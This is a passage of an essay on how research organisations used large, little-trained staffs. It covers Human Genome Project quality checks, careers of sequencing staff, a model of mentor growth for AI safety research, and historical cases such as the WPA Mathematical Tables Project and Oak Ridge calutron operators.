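The genome centres hired newcomers faster than experts could have trained them side by side, so they needed a way to check that the sequence was right without watching each person produce it. They relied on inspection, which means checking an output against a written specification of what counts as acceptable.

A mentor who finds a wrong base asks how the junior misread it and tries to correct the junior's judgement so that later readings will be better. An inspector only accepts or rejects the work. The inspector doesn't need to know who did it, and can even be a computer program.

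Inspection saves expert time only if it takes less of that time than supervision would. Suppose an expert would spend s minutes supervising the work on each clone. If the expert instead spends i minutes inspecting the result, a fraction r of the clones fail, and each failure takes the expert d minutes to sort out, then inspection is cheaper when

i + rd < s

Take some made-up figures: s = 60, i = 5, r = 0.1 and d = 120. Inspection then costs 5 + 0.1 × 120 = 17 minutes a clone, and the expert can cover more than three times as many clones as before. If half the clones fail, the cost rises to 65 minutes and the expert might as well go back to supervising. A centre therefore needs a cheap check and also a process that already works most of the time. (The formula ignores whatever juniors learn from being supervised, which they don't get from an inspector.)

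At first, checking a sequence took a trained eye. A sequencing machine produced a trace, a row of coloured peaks with one peak for each base. Ideally the peaks would be evenly spaced and separate. *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. I. Accuracy Assessment* (1998), by Ewing, Hillier and colleagues, explains that in real traces the first 50 or so peaks are noisy and the last ones are broad and lumpy. Sometimes the end of a fragment folds back on itself, which makes the fragment run through the gel too fast, so its peak appears too early and may hide under another. People had to learn which parts of a trace to distrust. According to a grant summary from the US medical research agency NIH, the need for such skilled labour was still a bottleneck in the late 1990s and made it harder for more laboratories to take part.

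### A score for every base

Brent Ewing and Phil Green dealt with much of this by writing phred, a program that reads a trace, calls the bases and gives each one a quality score. Green, in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, defines the score as

Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

where P is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. Solving for P gives P = 10^(−Q/10). A score of 20 therefore means a chance of 10⁻², or 1 in 100, that the base is wrong, and a score of 40 means 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Every ten points make an error ten times less likely.

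| Score | Chance that a base is wrong | Accuracy | Expected errors in a clone of 150,000 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 99% | 1,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 150 |
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 15 |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 1.5 |

The Human Genome Project's standard for finished sequence was at most one error in 10,000 bases. Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues report in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (1999) that the standard came from a 1996 workshop. A clone of 150,000 bases could meet it and still contain about 15 errors, and a whole genome could contain 300,000.

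Because the scores stand for probabilities, adding up the values of P gives the expected number of errors. Suppose 149,000 bases in a clone score 40 and the other 1,000 score 20. The expected number of errors is 14.9 + 10 = 24.9, so the clone fails. The doubtful bases are less than 1% of the clone but account for 40% of the expected errors. A finisher can bring the total down to 15 by getting better data for those 1,000 bases and raising their scores to 40, without looking at the rest.

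### Teaching a program what a trained eye looks for

The formula is simple, but estimating P for a base is hard when nobody knows the right answer. Green looked for measurable features that people seemed to use when judging a trace intuitively, and found four that worked well together. The first was how unevenly the peaks were spaced, measured as the widest gap among seven neighbouring peaks divided by the narrowest. The second and third compared the largest peak that phred had not counted as a base with the smallest that it had, over windows of seven and three peaks. The fourth was the distance to the nearest place where the peaks blurred together. All four take in neighbouring peaks because the signs of a mistake often appear beside it.

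To turn these measurements into probabilities, Green took reads from 18 clones of known sequence and marked each base right or wrong. He allowed 50 possible cut-offs for each of the four features, which gives 50⁴ = 6.25 million combinations. A computer found the combination that picked out the bases with the lowest error rate, recorded that rate, removed those bases and started again on the rest. This produced a table of 2,011 lines. To score a new base, phred measures the same features and goes down the table to the first line whose cut-offs the base meets.

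Laboratories had already finished the 18 clones, so their sequences were known. The calibration still depended on skilled people, but they had to establish the correct sequences for only 18 clones, and phred could then score any number of new reads. Phred called the bases in a trace in less than half a second, and Ewing and colleagues found that it made 40 to 50% fewer errors than the sequencing machines' own software.

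Green then tested the scores on 58 other clones. The predicted error rates mostly matched the real ones, and the scores agreed fairly well with the opinions of people who looked at the traces. A finisher also needs the scores to show which bases to check. If one base in a hundred is wrong, a program that gives every base a 1% chance of error is accurate on average but can't show this. In the human test clones, Phred could pick out about half of the usable bases as a group with fewer than one error in 10,000, though in the worm clones it could do this for only 16%.

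Green concluded that the best stretches of sequence needed no editing and no second read from the opposite strand. A finisher with a specification and a score for each base could tell when to stop, whereas the physicists who received equations for their laser's electrodes could not tell how much precision was enough.

The scores were wrong in some places. Two neighbouring peaks for the same letter sometimes merged into one without disturbing the spacing, an error that was also hard for a person to see. With one type of dye, the peak for a G that followed an A often vanished. Nearly all the reads Green had used for calibration came from a different type of dye, so the table contained few examples of this fault and the scores were too optimistic. Scores like these need recalibrating when the process changes, so someone has to notice the change.

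### Centres that checked each other

Phred scores single letters in a trace, so its scores cannot show that someone has mixed up two samples or that a program has joined the reads in the wrong order. Peer review, the usual check in science, would not have helped much either. According to Felsenfeld and colleagues, the centres were supposed to release data within 24 hours, no journal could have handled so much of it, and nobody was likely to repeat most of the work.

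The American genome institute therefore had the centres check each other's sequence. For a trial that began in September 1997, the organizers chose 37 of the 420 clones the participating centres had finished, and sent the raw data for each to two other centres. Those centres reassembled each sequence from the raw data, compared it with the public version, and did new sequencing to resolve the differences.

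Of the 36 clones the checkers could grade, 22 had fewer than one error in 10,000 bases and another ten had up to twice that rate. Three had more than one error in 2,000, which was bad enough that the checkers were allowed to stop there. The 37th was the wrong clone. More than half of the single-base errors looked like slips in manual editing, because the original data was good enough for the checkers to correct them.

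The checkers sometimes disagreed. For seven of the ten clones that narrowly failed, one of the two checkers had put the error rate within the standard. Felsenfeld and colleagues also report that the exercise required "an enormous amount of work" from centres already running at full capacity, and suggest that a single specialist centre do the checking.

Near the end of the project, the institute asked Richard Myers's group at Stanford to do a similar check. Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues report in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* that the group resequenced 197 clones from seven centres, about 34 million bases in all. Of these clones, 184 met the standard and 59 had no errors. The group also found 13 large errors, each affecting at least 50 bases in a row. After adjusting for each centre's contribution, it estimated that the finished genome had less than one wrong base in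 100,000, a tenth of the error rate the specification allowed.

That estimate rests on little more than 1% of the genome, and the group warned against extrapolating too far from it. The sample included none of the 6% that many small contributors finished. Quality depended most on which centre had done the work, partly because the centres judged differently when a region was finished, even with a written specification.

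Skilled people could not have checked the whole genome this way. The project could use such labor-intensive checks because phred scored every base and people rechecked only a small sample. This kept the average value of i in the formula low.

Managers also tracked progress through weekly reports, which Collins and colleagues describe, on how many finished bases each centre had deposited. If a centre fell behind, managers could give its finishing work to another, though they never had to. Eight scientists from the centres acted as chromosome coordinators, each ultimately responsible for ensuring that certain chromosomes met the agreed standard. The assembled genome had about 27,000 joins between neighbouring clones, or about 3,400 per coordinator, and the coordinators' reports let managers and sequencers check that each join was justified. Few mentors could follow that many decisions by juniors,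 but a coordinator could work through a list of joins and the evidence for each.

### How accurate does a genome have to be?

How accurate a sequence needs to be depends on what people want to do with it. Felsenfeld and colleagues point out that common single-letter differences between people occur about once every 1,000 bases. If a sequence also contains an error every 1,000 bases, someone who compares it with another person's DNA will find about as many errors as common differences. But a rough sequence may be good enough for finding genes.

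In 1994, Robert Waterston saw how much the choice of standard mattered. "The hard part, we knew, was making the sequence perfect," he recalled. According to Sulston, Waterston proposed that their two centres each produce 200 million bases a year at 99.9% accuracy instead of 99.99%, with software doing the assembly and editing. Each would also continue to finish about 10 million bases a year by hand. With a third group, they could cover the genome in five years, at about $20 million a year per centre.

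The plan allowed 150 errors in a 150,000-base clone, where the old standard allowed 15. In return, the centres could put off most of the finishing, which needed skilled people, but they would still have to do it eventually. At 10 million bases a year each, the two centres would have needed 150 years to finish the genome, so they would have had to expand finishing enormously later.

When Waterston presented the plan to the heads of other genome laboratories in December 1994, nobody seriously challenged the arithmetic, but many worried that once a draft existed, everyone would lose interest in finishing it. Sulston thought biologists would gain more from an imperfect sequence soon than from a perfect one in 2005, and worm researchers had been grateful for unfinished data. The funders were more cautious and gave both centres much less than they had asked for. In 1996 Francis Collins announced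 American pilot projects to produce finished sequence.

In his 2002 memoir, Sulston called this a big mistake. Francis Collins had no regrets. He told Sulston that the project had to bring in less experienced centres, so insisting on quality at the start was a way to be sure "we didn't end up with a mess".

In 1999 the project adopted a draft-first plan after all, and people did not lose interest in finishing. The finished share of the human sequence rose from 25% in 2001 to 99% in 2003, according to *Assessing the Quality of Finished Genomic Sequence*. That answers the main objection to Waterston's plan, but it doesn't prove that the plan would have worked in 1994, when there was no phred and most centres had finished little human DNA. Collins's argument seems right for those centres, since people who have never finished a clone can't easily tell what is wrong with a draft. His argument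 is weaker for Waterston and Sulston, whose teams had already finished millions of bases of worm DNA.

### Faults, repairs and unhappy staff

Rejecting a clone does not explain what went wrong with it. When Green first tested phred, the bases that scored 40 or more appeared to contain more errors than they should have. He examined the suspicious reads one at a time and found that phred had read many of the letters correctly. Some reads came from contaminated samples. In others, the DNA had mutated while growing in bacteria, or a program had matched the read to the wrong copy of a repeated sequence. Green removed only 45 of about 53,000 reads, but choosing them required someone who understood the whole process, from the bacteria to the software.

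Finishing still needed people for much the same reason. A low score showed the finisher where the problem was, but not how to fix it.

The directors also couldn't learn from checking DNA how well they were running the place. Sulston's centre was one of the two most productive in the world when its directors, on a weekend course, heard the results of the staff survey. Sulston had had no idea things were so bad. He recalls that some of the staff were quite unhappy, and that remarks about "piss-ups and breweries" were among the milder ones, a reference to the British saying that a hopeless manager couldn't organize a piss-up (a drinking session) in a brewery.

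The directors afterwards set up a hierarchy and gradually added levels to it so that people who did well could move up. They also held a yearly retreat to discuss scientific policy and reflect on their work. Sulston credits Murray Cairns, the former brewing manager, with helping them see that "both a factory and a laboratory" needed people who knew how to manage.

### The regions that every centre missed

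If two inspectors each miss one fault in ten at random, only one fault in a hundred will get past both. But if they use the same method, they may miss the same faults, and a third inspector using that method will miss them too, as happened with the human genome.

All the main centres sequenced DNA that they had first cloned, mostly in bacteria. Some highly repetitive stretches cloned poorly, so the clones contained too little of them. Even when a centre had the DNA, a read of a few hundred bases from the middle of a long repeat could not be traced to a particular copy. A checker who reassembled the same reads would have the same problem. The Stanford group went further and made fresh reads, but from the centres' own clones, and Schmutz and colleagues say that they compared each sequence with the clone and not with the genome. They could not have detected the loss of any DNA that dropped out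 before the clone reached them. Felsenfeld and colleagues had warned in 1999 that exchanging files could not reveal gaps between clones, and that finding them would take a different method, such as a comparison with uncloned DNA.

The project's scientists also checked the finished sequence by making a new set of clones, each about 40,000 bases long, and reading both ends of each one. If the two ends lay much closer together in the finished sequence than they should have, some DNA was probably missing in between. They found 242 suspicious places and estimated that 50 to 100 were real errors, each missing about 5,000 bases.

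The project had openly decided not to attempt heterochromatin, the tightly packed and very repetitive DNA around the middle of each chromosome and in a few other places. Of the 341 gaps in the finished sequence, the 33 in heterochromatin contained about 198 million bases, while the other 308 contained only 28 million. Because the specification excluded heterochromatin, the project could meet its goals without it. UCSC Genomics Institute's *The (near) complete sequence of a human genome* puts the excluded part at upwards of 10% of the genome in the first drafts, and calls it "underappreciated ever since".

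Later scientists kept improving the reference sequence but closed few of the remaining gaps. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) reports that parts of the sequence were also wrong. Errors are worse for users than gaps because nothing marks where they are. One arm of chromosome 21, for instance, seemed to contain sequence duplicated by mistake.

Nurk and colleagues closed the gaps with two newer sequencing methods that don't require growing the DNA in bacteria. One produced reads of more than 100,000 bases, long enough to cross many repeats and reach recognizable DNA, but more than 5% of the letters were wrong. The other produced reads of about 20,000 bases with an error rate of 0.1%, accurate enough to tell nearly identical copies of a repeat apart. They also chose an unusual cell line whose two copies of each chromosome are almost the same, so they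 did not have to separate the mother's version from the father's.

Their sequence covers every chromosome except Y without gaps. It adds nearly 200 million bases, including 99 genes that probably code for proteins, and has about one error in ten million bases. The older finished sequence was ten times more accurate than its specification required, but its quality scores covered only the bases that had been read.

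## What production staff learned and whether they became researchers

A production line can work around a shortage of mentors if people who have never had one can do useful work on it, but it ends the shortage only if enough of those people later become mentors. The genome centres clearly worked around theirs, because they hired hundreds of people with little training and the sequence passed inspection. It is much harder to find out whether those people became researchers, and nobody seems to have counted how many did.

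The fullest account of the staff is a doctoral thesis, *Accomplishing Sequencing the Human Genome* (2008), by the sociologist Andrew Bartlett. He visited a large sequencing centre three times in 2006 and interviewed 27 people there. He keeps the centre anonymous, calling it "the Institute", and uses pseudonyms for the interviewees.

### Production, Pre-Finishing and Finishing

Six of the 27 worked in or managed Production, which prepared the DNA and ran the sequencing machines. Seven came from Pre-Finishing, where staff carried out a varied but fixed set of laboratory reactions to fill gaps and improve poor stretches of sequence. Eight came from Finishing. The other six were two scientists, two engineers, a senior sequencing manager and an administrator. Bartlett had also done six interviews elsewhere, including one with a technician who had briefly worked in a laboratory connected with the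 genome project.

The Institute's staff agreed that status rose with each stage of the work. Alice, a finisher, said that finishing required people to be "a little more intelligent" than production did. The Institute looked for people with PhDs for the next stage, annotation, which identifies what the sequence contains. Brian, who managed a Pre-Finishing team, thought the ranking was artificial. He believed people had begun to look down on Production only when it and Finishing became separate teams in late 1998, though neither could have survived without the other.

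Managers introduced Bartlett to their own staff, and he interviewed people at work, so some of them may have been guarded. A bigger problem for judging whether production staff became researchers is that, as Bartlett acknowledges, his method was badly suited to finding people who had left. Production workers who had left to do a doctorate would be missing from the study, along with those who had quit out of boredom.

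### "A glorified factory"

Bartlett found that most people had been strongly committed to the work, although he had expected sequencing to be run like a grim factory. They were proud of sequencing the human genome and wanted to finish before the private company racing them. They also liked the frequent parties and the informal bosses. Brian remembered colleagues working from six in the morning until midnight if the job needed it, and the whole place going to the pub on days when there was nothing to do. Jill, a Finishing manager, said she often stayed until seven or eight in the evening "because I wanted to", although nobody expected it of her.

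Many of the same people regretted what the Institute had become. Brian said that once managers had split the staff into specialist teams, people stopped identifying with a particular piece of DNA and just wanted to get it done. Victoria, a finisher, complained about targets. Helen, another finisher, liked how much more she could do with the new software but said it made the job feel like factory work. Mark, a senior Production manager, was the only person Bartlett interviewed who was unreservedly pleased about the change.

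By 2006, Jill found that people worked the hours they were paid for and no more. She put this down partly to age, since the early staff had been young and single and now had families. Brian disagreed, saying that even people who had been there from the start had changed. The end of the human genome project probably mattered too. Elizabeth, a finisher, still told people that she had worked on the human genome, but she didn't mention her current work on zebrafish.

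Complaints about factory work came more often from science graduates, many of whom had the more interesting jobs. Several people in the most repetitive jobs were less critical. Abi, who had worked in a factory before joining Production, flatly denied that the Institute was like one. She was amazed that her colleagues could wander in, have a coffee, do a bit of work and then have another coffee. Claudia, who had come to Pre-Finishing from manufacturing, called the place "a glorified factory", but cleaner and with more perks. Bartlett attributes the difference to people judging the Institute against the places they had come from, or had trained to work in.

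With so few interviewees, this finding is only suggestive, but it is plausible and discouraging for AI safety. Most applicants to the field's fellowships hope to become researchers, so they would probably find production work more disappointing than a former factory worker did.

Committed staff do not necessarily learn to do research. Bartlett found that people at the Institute worked with little supervision and organized much of their own day, but he distinguishes this from a scientist's autonomy, which includes choosing what to study. Finishers used judgement about how to repair a sequence, but they did not decide which genome to sequence or whether sequencing was the right way to answer a biological question. Someone could therefore become an excellent finisher without acquiring much research taste.

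### How automation closed a career path

According to Susan, the senior sequencing manager, the Institute's founders originally planned 17 teams of ten people, each of which would take DNA through every step from making the fragments to finishing. They had not intended to build a factory, but a specialist group had to take over making the fragments almost at once. Teams that combined sequencing with finishing lasted until the Institute began to expand to sequence the human genome.

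Early on, new staff started on the sequencing machines and learned the rest of the process as they went. Some became finishers without a degree. Megan, who had joined when Production staff did everything by hand, said managers had expected her generation to move up. Most of them had, and were now running teams.

By 2006 that route had largely closed. Robots did much of the work in Production, and Megan said the Institute was unlikely to hire graduates there because the job was too routine. Finishing recruited almost only graduates. A newcomer without a degree could still get a job in Production but had much less chance of making a career from it. Bartlett describes this as deskilling, meaning that the job needs less skill and the worker learns less from doing it.

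He compares the Institute with a pharmaceutical firm that Keefe and Potosky studied in 1997. The firm had put people with higher degrees into routine quality control, with disastrous results, because they found the work boring and even demeaning. It stopped hiring such people for technical jobs but still required its managers to have a degree, so it always had to bring managers in from outside.

Some jobs disappeared. In the late 1990s about 20 people worked in shifts around the clock to pour gels for the sequencing machines. Then the Institute bought capillary machines, which didn't need gels poured. In 1999 more than 300 people produced 25 to 30 million bases a day, and by 2006 about 130 could produce the same amount. The Institute treated the gel pourers well. Two of them, Julia and Maggie, moved through a series of other jobs to permanent places in Pre-Finishing, and they thought everyone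 who wanted to stay had been able to.

The Institute also helped staff to study. Managers put on lectures about the science behind the work, and some staff took degrees on day release. One senior scientist told Bartlett that the Institute had run "a sort of apprenticeship system" for staff who had dropped out of university or stopped at A-levels. Later, some staff complained that support for degrees had declined. Managers had also narrowed the pay bands, so that a finisher like Alice could earn more only through promotion. She had the impression that managers now wanted people to move on after a few years.

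A determined person could still move between jobs. Joe, who had never had a scientific job before, started by preparing DNA, then ran sequencing reactions, assisted the finishers and became a finisher himself. He disliked sitting at a desk and never seeing anything completed, so he moved to quality control and eventually helped to develop laboratory robots. Elizabeth joined from school, took a degree and left Production for one of the Institute's small research laboratories, where she was surprised to find that a technician's work was not much more interesting.

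The Institute's rapid growth was probably another reason, besides automation, that early recruits did better. It had 34 staff at the end of its first year and more than 500 by the end of 1999. An organization growing that fast needs many new managers and tends to promote people who already work there. When growth slows, later recruits find those jobs filled, even if they have learned just as much. Whether automation or growth mattered more, a field that copied the genome centres should expect its first production staff to rise much further than those who follow.

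### Where they went next

Sulston was upset at first when people left the Sanger Centre, and wondered why they wouldn't want to see the project through. He came to think turnover was healthy, because the organization was changing quickly and a person who suited one stage might not suit the next. He also decided the centre was training and educating people "just like a university".

Sulston added that this training served the needs of industry, especially in Britain. That is a benefit, but a university also trains people who stay on to teach the next generation. He does not claim that the sequencing staff stayed on to teach, and he gives no numbers.

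In the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Celebrations, community, and a common aim* (2023), Siobhan Austin-Guest recalls that new technology eliminated her job as a finisher. She became a project coordinator and then a service representative in the sequencing department, and still enjoyed supporting other people's science. Eva Amsen's *Life After Sequencing* reports that John Burton, who managed a production team at the Sanger Centre, became a schoolteacher and mainly teaches physics.

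Christine Fosker had just graduated and was thinking about a PhD when she saw an advertisement for finishers in 1996. She finished more than 30 million bases, about 1% of the human genome, and compared the work to a jigsaw with no picture. She now has a doctorate and heads the office that supports research faculty at another genomics centre, as the Earlham Institute's *Memories of sequencing the human genome to mark seven decades of DNA* reports.

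Cordelia Langford rose furthest. She missed the grades she needed to study medicine, worked as a technician, eventually earned a PhD and now runs a department of about 300 people at the Sanger Institute. But she told Genetics Unzipped that she had joined the centre to work in a specialist chromosome laboratory, so she did not start on the production line.

Institutes and magazines tend to choose former staff with a good story to tell, so these four accounts probably make production work look like better research training than it was. Even so, none describes someone who went from the production line to leading a research group. They describe work in management, administration, technical services and teaching. A field needs people who can do those jobs, but such people do not replace research mentors.

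### The fear for young scientists

Some biologists worried from the beginning that the genome project would be bad for training. Walter Gilbert presented his $3 billion cost estimate at a June 1986 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. The geneticist David Botstein warned that the project might "indenture all of us, especially the young people, to this enormous thing", which he compared to the Space Shuttle. The audience applauded. According to *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of Cook-Deegan's history *The Gene Wars* (1994), Gilbert's estimate had brought out fears that younger scientists there had been holding back.

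In a 1995 article cited by Bartlett, Hilgartner records two related objections, that the project would leave fewer training places for young scientists and involve a great deal of drudgery. The centres mostly spared young scientists the drudgery by leaving it to other staff and machines. Gilbert was unsympathetic and suggested that many of the critics were really afraid of losing their jobs to technology.

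The fear about training places was mainly that sequencing centres would take grants away from ordinary laboratories, which would then train fewer students. Gilbert had told the Cold Spring Harbor meeting that the project should not compete with individual scientists' grants, and separate funding could in principle prevent such competition.

Mike Fortun, in *Open Reading Frames*, takes almost the opposite view from Botstein. He lists training a next generation of scientists among the really important things that happened while the press was watching the race to finish. He gives no figures, and many of those scientists presumably learned by developing the new methods and software rather than by doing production work.

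The objection is stronger in a field that is short of mentors. A government can pay for sequencing centres and student grants at the same time, but an experienced researcher who spends a year designing a production line has less time to teach.

### Moving mentors into production

The growth formula can show how much this would slow the field's growth. The hypothetical field from before has 100 mentors with three juniors each. Training lasts three years, 30% of trainees become mentors, and 5% of mentors leave each year. In this scenario, 20 of the mentors stop taking juniors and instead design production lines that employ 20 people each. All these figures are illustrative.

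The other 80 mentors have 240 juniors and the production lines employ 400 people, so the number of places rises from 300 to 640. Of the 240 juniors, 80 finish each year and 24 of them become mentors. The field still loses five of its 100 experienced people each year, so the number of mentors grows by 19% a year, compared with 25% before the change.

To make up the difference, six of the 400 production staff would have to become mentors each year, which is 1.5% of them. More generally, let f be the fraction of mentors who move, k the number of people each of them employs, and p the share of production staff who become mentors each year. Then

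growth rate = (1 − f)sg/T + fkp − a

With the move, the field loses fsg/T new mentors from apprenticeship and gains fkp from production. These are equal when p = sg/(Tk). Since f cancels out, the share needed to break even is the same whether the field moves five mentors or fifty, but it does depend on how many people each line employs.

| Production staff per mentor moved | Total places | Share who must become mentors each year |
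|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 3% |
| 20 | 640 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 1,040 | 0.75% |

If AI agents took over some of the junior jobs, each line would employ fewer people and a larger share of them would have to become mentors.

If people stay in production for four years on average, reaching a share of 1.5% a year means that about 6% of everyone hired must end up able to train researchers. The genome centres' records do not show whether they came close to this. Deskilling would probably also lower the share over time by making it harder for staff to work their way up from production.

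The shortfall in mentors would be easy to miss because the field would look much bigger. If a fifth of mentors always worked on production and none of the production staff became mentors, the field would have about 570 mentors after ten years, compared with 930 if everyone had kept teaching. But it would still have more places in total, and would go on having more for about 15 years.

Moving mentors temporarily would set the field back far less. If the 20 returned to teaching after two years, the field would have about 9% fewer mentors than otherwise, a delay of about five months. This assumes the lines could then run without them, but the genome centres never reached that point and kept skilled people close to production to repair and improve the process.

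The formula also overstates production's contribution, because it counts production staff as if they could become mentors without an apprenticeship. Most of them would need one, and would have to take one of the 240 places that the remaining mentors offer. In that case, production can increase the number of new mentors only by supplying better apprentices. To get back to 30 new mentors a year from 240 places, the share of apprentices who become mentors would have to rise from 30% to 37.5%.

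That seems more achievable. Employers would have a year or two of production work, rather than a three-month fellowship, to see who is careful and who wants to know why a step keeps failing, though they would learn less about who can choose a good research question.

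## Other research efforts that used large staffs with little training

Research organizations before and after the genome centres also gave most of their work to people who were not researchers. The work involved arithmetic, photographs of particles, uranium and images of a fly's brain. In each case someone had to specify an output, train people to produce it and check the results, and experts still did part of the work themselves.

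### Clerks who could only add

In 1938 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created jobs for unemployed Americans during the Depression, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. Scientists and engineers still calculated by hand and looked up logarithms, sines and similar functions in printed books. The project produced such books, with values correct to a stated number of decimal places.

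Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had been keeping the books for a hat store, directed the mathematical work of the Math Tables Project. The historian David Alan Grier writes in MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* that the project had 450 computers, as people who calculated were then called, and 12 mathematicians, or more than 37 computers per mathematician. Earlier computing offices had mostly employed well-educated assistants who could work independently, Grier writes in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (1998).

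Most of Blanch's human computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided, according to *Prehistory*, a history by NIST, the US standards agency. The computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had to combine the two colours handed the sheet to another group.

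The project's 1941 table of natural logarithms shows how far a mathematician could simplify a calculation. It covers every whole number up to 99,999, to 16 decimal places. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) explains that the project began with an 18th-century table by Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, which included the prime numbers up to 10,009. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so for most larger numbers a clerk only had to add.

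A larger prime has no factors to add up, but the numbers on either side of it are even, so they do. The logarithm of a prime n is almost the average of its neighbours' logarithms, and the exact relation is

ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + ½ ln(n²/(n² − 1))

The last term is very nearly 1/(2n² − 1). For 10,037, the first prime beyond Wolfram's table, the neighbours are 10,036 = 2 × 2 × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239. The average of their logarithms is too small by about 0.000000005, and using the approximation for this correction makes no difference until about the 26th decimal place. It takes a mathematician to find the formula and prove that it is accurate enough, but using it requires only some additions, a halving and one small correction.

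Like the genome centres later, Blanch had the problem that people who used the same method tended to make the same mistakes. So she had the computers check for errors by taking differences rather than relying on repeated calculations. They subtracted each entry from the next, then subtracted those differences from each other, and so on. Over a short stretch most functions behave much like polynomials, so after a few rounds the differences should be nearly constant. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49, for instance, differ by 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and those numbers all differ by 2. If someone writes 17 instead of 16, the second set of differences becomes 2, 3, 0, 3, 2. A clerk can see that there is an error near the middle without knowing what a polynomial is.

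For the logarithms, the staff also added up entries in groups of ten and compared the totals with a separate British table. They found no errors in either table, but they found 13 faulty entries in Wolfram's table, which seem to have been mostly misprints.

The mathematicians themselves chose the methods, designed the worksheets, set the starting values and did the final checks. Finding useful methods took a lot of work because they were scattered across astronomy, physics and engineering, and Blanch had to send assistants round the city's libraries to look for them. Even the supervising mathematicians were new to numerical analysis, and Blanch trained them with help from British experts, according to MacTutor's *Ida Rhodes*. The worksheets meant that the mathematicians didn't have to teach 450 workers mathematics, but the workers still needed looking after. Many had polio, tuberculosis,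 epilepsy or other disabilities, and Rhodes, a mathematician who had also been a nurse, spent much of the day caring for them. She and Blanch began their own work in the evening, when everybody had left, according to Rankin in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*.

The WPA's Mathematical Tables Project published 28 volumes by Grier's count and 37 by NIST's. The tables show that people who knew hardly any mathematics could produce results that mathematicians trusted. They are little evidence of whether the method was cheap, because the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible. Most of the staff therefore worked with pencil and paper, although desk calculators were common.

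One member of the National Academy of Sciences wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships instead, which he guessed would support up to 30 mathematics students. He also argued, out of prejudice, that poor people could not be scientists. But he had identified a real choice between employing 450 people to make tables now and training up to 30 more mathematicians for the future.

Grier responds that the project also trained people. Its veterans edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964) and wrote most of it, and many of them had learned on the computing floor and in lunchtime seminars. Blanch also gave harder operations to computers who learned more. But Milton Abramowitz, one of the handbook's two editors, was already on the technical staff for the 1941 logarithms, and Rhodes had a master's degree before joining. The handbook is therefore good evidence that the project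 trained its mathematicians, but weaker evidence that it trained the people who did the addition.

### Looking for particles on film

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid on the point of boiling. A charged particle that passes through it leaves a trail of bubbles, which a camera records. In the 1950s Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley built a series of chambers filled with liquid hydrogen, the largest 72 inches long. The chambers produced far more photographs than physicists could study themselves.

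Alvarez anticipated this in April 1955, before the big chamber existed, when he wrote a plan that called for semi-automatic measuring devices and for computers that would reconstruct the tracks in three dimensions and calculate the particles' momenta. According to *Bubbles 40, The Berkeley Programme* (Stevenson, 1993), which quotes Alvarez at length, nobody had yet applied any of these techniques. Stevenson and two other young physicists had been exhausting themselves "trying to keep up with Luie's ideas", and the plan let other people do much of the work that would otherwise have fallen to them next.

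The specified output was a list of particular kinds of collisions and decays, called events, with measurements of each. Scanners searched the film for the right patterns of tracks. Operators then marked the position of each event and several points along its tracks, using machines that punched the coordinates onto cards, and a computer calculated the rest. Berkeley Lab puts the volume at about 1.5 million events a year. A physicist spending one minute on each would have needed more than 12 working years to go through one year's events.

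Scanners did not need a physics degree, because they worked from written criteria. Madeleine Znoy, who scanned film at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, recalled that physicists set the criteria. She began with a pencil and paper, noting where each interaction had happened and how many tracks it had. The physicists decided which events mattered and what they meant. Alvarez could have tried to automate the scanning as well, but he thought people were better than any computer at recognizing patterns and wanted to use that ability, as the historian Peter Galison recounts in *Image and Logic* (1997).

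Physics provided an unusually good check. Energy and momentum are the same before and after a collision, so if the measured tracks did not balance, either someone had measured them badly or an unseen particle had carried something away. This could not reveal events that a scanner had missed altogether. For that, groups commonly had some of the film scanned twice. If the first scanner finds n₁ events, the second n₂, and both find b of the same ones, the estimated total is

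N = n₁n₂/b

Suppose the scanners find 900 and 850 events, with 810 in common. The first scanner found 810 of the second's 850, or about 95%, so the total should be about 900/0.953 = 944. Together they found 940, so about four are missing. As with Blanch's problem, the estimate will be too low if some events are hard for anyone to see.

The work was demanding and repetitive. At the Weizmann Institute in Israel, scanners stopped work for a few hours every Thursday to attend lectures, and those interviewed for the institute's *The Scanners' Story* said the physicists treated them as part of the team. Znoy later worked for one large CERN experiment and then for the electronics coordination team of another. Like most of the former sequencing staff whose careers are on record, she stayed close to research but did not go on to direct it.

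### The uranium machines at Oak Ridge

The job of the operators at Oak Ridge in Tennessee seems much less suitable for a beginner than a clerk's or a scanner's, because they had to control an unpredictable machine while it ran and could not stop to think.

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which was needed for the first atomic bomb used in war, from the far more common uranium-238. Its machines, called calutrons, heated uranium salts into a vapour, gave the atoms an electric charge and sent them round a semicircle in a magnetic field. The heavier atoms followed a slightly wider path and landed in a different receiver. An operator sat at a control panel and adjusted knobs to keep the beam strong and on target.

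At Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had developed the calutrons, everyone who ran one had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering, according to Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, a column on the plant's history. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, worried that the plant would need hundreds or thousands of PhDs. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the plant, could not hire enough people of any kind, so it tried young women straight from high school. Robert Livingston, who had come from Berkeley, called this "more or less an act of faith". Y-12 had 22,000 workers at its peak, and the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* puts the number of young women who operated the calutrons at about 10,000.

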